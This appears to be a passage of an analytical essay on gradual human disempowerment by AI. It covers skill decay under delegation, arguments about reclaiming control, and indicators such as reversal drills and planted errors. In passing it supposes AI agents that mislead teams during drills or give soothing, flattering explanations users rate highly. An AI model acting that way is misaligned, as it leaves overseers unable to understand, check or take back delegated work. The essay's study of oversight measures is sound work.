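| Competence falls by ten points a year, in a straight line | 4 years | 1 year | 90% |

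Where the deadline comes before delegation begins, no alarm can help. The company has to keep some people in practice from the first day.

If a company's competitors stop training people, the company may have nobody to hire and few people left to teach beginners, so rebuilding takes six years instead of three. The deadline has then already passed, even though the company has done nothing and its own test results haven't changed. Someone therefore has to count trainees across the whole profession as well as in each firm.

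Real rates of decline seem to vary widely. Park and colleagues converted earlier studies into forgetting rates of 2% a week for endoscopists, 1% a month for people navigating by GPS and 0.2% a month for airline pilots. If those rates continued, endoscopists would fall to 60% of their starting skill after about six months, GPS users after just over four years and pilots after 21 years.

No company should use one of these numbers as its own, because each comes from a single measured decline. The number for pilots was also calculated by treating a 38% failure rate on a task as a 38% fall in average skill. The Japanese endoscopists, who showed no decline, would never reach the limit. A company would do better to test its own staff at least three times, because two results can't show whether a decline is steady.

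People's skills may not decline gradually. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) proposes that people who delegate enough cross a threshold at which their unaided performance drops suddenly, and it states that a strictly linear decline would refute the idea. If the paper is right, competence tests could look normal until it was too late, so the company would have to track what maintains competence, such as hours of practice.

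Ordinary performance figures would be even worse at warning in time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more whenever AI outperforms her, and who loses skill as she delegates. With the paper's standard settings, she starts with a skill of 0.4 out of 1 and delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Error is the squared distance from a perfect score, so her average error is 0.33 at first, compared with 0.36 if she worked alone. But she practises less, delegates more and ends up with no skill and a permanent error of 0.25, whereas without AI her error would have approached zero.

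If the same learner starts by delegating 20% of her tasks, she overtakes the AI and eventually stops using it. At the start, delegating 30% gives slightly better results, so a manager comparing the two rates would probably recommend the wrong one. Huang and Vishnoi also find that better AI can make delegation look beneficial for longer. They don't claim that their model predicts how fast real people learn.

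### Asking for control back

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues reply that if AI reliably does what its users intend, people who want control back can ask for it. A loyal AI manager would explain the loans to the bakery owner, give her the suppliers' numbers and train two new bakers. It would probably have warned her in the first year. However much skill she had lost, she could use the AI to regain control, so the loss would not be permanent. A good AI tutor might also cut rebuilding time from three years to one, which in the timing example would move the deadline from year 1.8 to year 3.8.

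*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the original paper, argues that if AI were aligned, the heads of governments and AI companies could have truthful assistants that warned them of their own coming disempowerment, and that these leaders are few enough to coordinate. The essay grants that most people could lose power to a small elite, but it rates the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, as about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also recommends postponing much of the work, since a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun.

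Waiting is the weakest part of this approach, because in several rows of the timing table the problem becomes visible only after the deadline has passed.

Competition is a more general problem. The owner can ask for her bakeries back, but if running them herself makes her bread more expensive than her rivals', she may not keep them long. The critics can answer that an AI could compete just as hard on her behalf and still leave the final decisions to her. That seems right about her legal authority, which takes almost no time or money to preserve. But understanding the business takes hours of her time every week, and a rival who doesn't bother saves those hours.

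She also has to know there is something to ask for. If she can no longer follow the accounts, she can't tell an honest explanation from a soothing one, and the argument depends on her getting the honest one. When arguing the other side, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that companies might stop selling truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. Users gave high ratings to disempowering conversations with Claude, which makes this more plausible.

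In an institution, it may be unclear who could ask. Kulveit replied in the essay's comments that a government's AI systems would serve the state as an institution, and officials would rubber-stamp what the systems produced. If the systems instead served one person, such as a president, the result would be closer to a dictatorship. He compared the officials to the British king, who can't spend the taxes that the state still raises in his name. Another commenter objected that English kings hardly lost their power unnoticed, since one of them was beheaded over it. That is a fair objection to the word "gradual", but the kings lost their power even though they noticed it going.

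The critics' case is therefore strongest where one person has undisputed authority and can check what she gets, and weaker for a ministry or an electorate. An organisation could test whether the critics are right about its own work by running a reversal drill. It would pick a delegated process at random, give a team thirty days to take it back with the agent's help, and then run it for a week without the agent. If the agent misleads the team, it was not reliable. If the team can't do the work, the skill or the records have gone. If managers cancel the drill because it costs too much, competition has already limited what they can ask for.

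### When less power is not a loss

People could also hold a shrinking share of power without being worse off. Europe's landed aristocrats lost much of their relative power during industrialisation, but many still lived comfortably, and most other people gained. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that handing decisions to aligned AI could even increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better at getting them what they want. It also matters who loses power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society from a loss of democratic control.

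A measure should therefore track what people can still secure and change, not their share of all decisions. Suppose people make 90 of a city's 100 important decisions a year. Later the city makes 1,000 a year, and people make 95 of them, including the original 90. Their share has fallen from 90% to 9.5%, but they control everything they used to and a little more. Chin and colleagues similarly hold that humanity might keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

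Relative power still matters when interests conflict. If companies run by AI want the same land or electricity as a town, how much the town can secure depends on how far they can outbid it. Guaranteed value accounts for this because it is calculated on the assumption that the other side does its worst. Measures of the share of decisions or of people's current satisfaction don't account for it.

### Comparing the indicators

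The table judges each indicator by the four tests for a useful one.

| Indicator | Distinguishes lost control from delegation? | Changes in time? | Resists gaming and shifting standards? | Practical to collect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work or decisions that AI handles | No: two firms can delegate equally and differ in control | Early, but shows only where to look | Poorly: firms choose what counts as an AI decision | Yes, from logs |
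| Empowerment, POWER and the human power metric | Partly: they ignore a mere transfer of work, but each has blind spots | Not if the loss arrives with the next update | Partly: the result depends on who lists the goals or outcomes | Difficult outside small cases |
| Guaranteed value | Partly: it also flags trustworthy helpers | Yes: it falls as soon as exposure grows | Fairly well, if someone verifies what the agent can do | Difficult outside small cases |
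| Make-up of decisive coalitions | Yes, if it reflects how people really vote | Yes: it can change before voting power does | Poorly, if firms count only formal votes | Feasible for a few recurring decisions |
| Records of who can change each task | Yes, if someone checks them | Yes | Poorly: a firm can write in a manager's name | Yes |
| Numbers of trainees and of staff who can work unaided | Partly: they may lack the authority to take over | Yes: trainees disappear years before experts | Fairly well, though firms can relabel jobs | Yes |
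| Occupational skill statistics | No: supervisors who can change nothing count as skilled | Late | Poorly: job categories go out of date | Yes, they already exist |
| Surveys of task discretion | No: the engineer with ten agents got the top score | Late, with years between rounds | Poorly: people get used to having less say | Yes, but expensive |
| Survey questions about the last correction or appeal | Mostly | Only after something has gone wrong | Better, because they concern events | Yes |
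| Approval and override rates | No: good agents and tired reviewers look alike | Perhaps, since firms can check them daily | Poorly: clicking is easy | Yes |
| Lists of agents' permissions | Partly: they show exposure, not the ability to cope | Yes: they change before any harm | Fairly well, if technical staff verify them | Yes |
| Gap between the review that work needs and gets | Partly: a reviewed change may still not be understood | Yes | Poorly: firms judge their own needs | With effort |
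| Tests of work without AI | Yes for skill, no for authority | Yes, unless the loss is sudden | Well, if someone else picks the tasks | Expensive, and sometimes risky |
| Planted errors | Yes for noticing errors | Yes | Well, until reviewers learn the pattern | With effort |
| Comprehension audits | Yes for understanding | Yes | Well, with outside auditors and short notice | Expensive, and so far untried |
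| Reversal drills | Yes: people either take the work back or fail to | Yes, if small and frequent | Well, if nobody knows which process is next | The most expensive |

Most of the indicators that are cheap and give early warning can't distinguish delegation from lost control. The ones that can are expensive, so a firm could use the cheap ones to decide where to use them. For example, if an agent gains permission to sign contracts in the same quarter as the last trainee leaves the contracts team, that team should have the next drill.

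*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests studying whether financial transactions become irreversible in practice before a person has really reviewed them. This takes little work to measure, and companies should record it too. A bank, for example, could calculate it from its timestamps. If staff review all 1,000 of a day's large payments but finish 700 of the reviews after the money has gone, the review rate is 100%, even though people could have stopped only 300 of the payments.

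### Thresholds, and what happens when they become targets

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation that would also cover democratic governance and critical infrastructure. These levels would depend on how much legitimacy each kind of decision needs and how reversible it has to be. They suggest that NIST, the US standards agency, could add the make-up of decisive coalitions to its measures of AI risk. They also propose testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. To pass, it would have to maintain its people's expertise, its institutional knowledge and the settings in which people deliberate.

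Nobody has agreed on where to set the limits. Moon and Boudreaux say no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human decision-making. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call for research to find the tipping points.

In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability collapses when AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. GPT-4 averaged 86% on this measure across four benchmarks in March 2023, but a less generous estimate of its bar exam result lowers the average to 83%, below the threshold. Every later model they list is well above it. The threshold gives a company little to act on, because whether GPT-4 crossed it depends on one exam, and AI has been past it since 2024 at the latest. Park and colleagues themselves call the threshold a hypothesis.

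For now, organisations would have to set their own limits by working backwards from how long recovery would take, and they should leave a margin for error. If a company's tests are accurate to within five points, an alarm set at 82% could sound too late, while one set at 87% would sound about six months earlier but cause more false alarms. Boudreaux told RAND that the trend matters most. For example, yearly results of 100, 90 and 81 are more alarming than a steady 80.

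Any limit with consequences will also change how people behave. Suppose a regulator decides that staff who never override an AI system can't be paying attention, and requires them to override 5% of its recommendations. A loan officer with 1,000 recommendations a month now needs 50 overrides. She can get them by changing the repayment date on 50 loans, without reading the other 950. Her override rate would then no longer be even weak evidence of her attention. A minimum committee size would create the same problem, because it is easier to add a member than to add one who reads the papers.

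Secrecy and random selection help, but choosing a test that is hard to pass without building the capacity it measures helps more. If a company prepares for reversal drills by having its staff practise, the drills have served their purpose. The staff may need a lot of practice. In Park and colleagues' simulations, doing a fifth of tasks without AI nearly doubled human capability, from 0.16 to 0.31, but capability passed 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only when people did two-fifths of tasks without AI. A company could pass more cheaply by hiring contractors for the week of the drill, so the auditor should choose the week.
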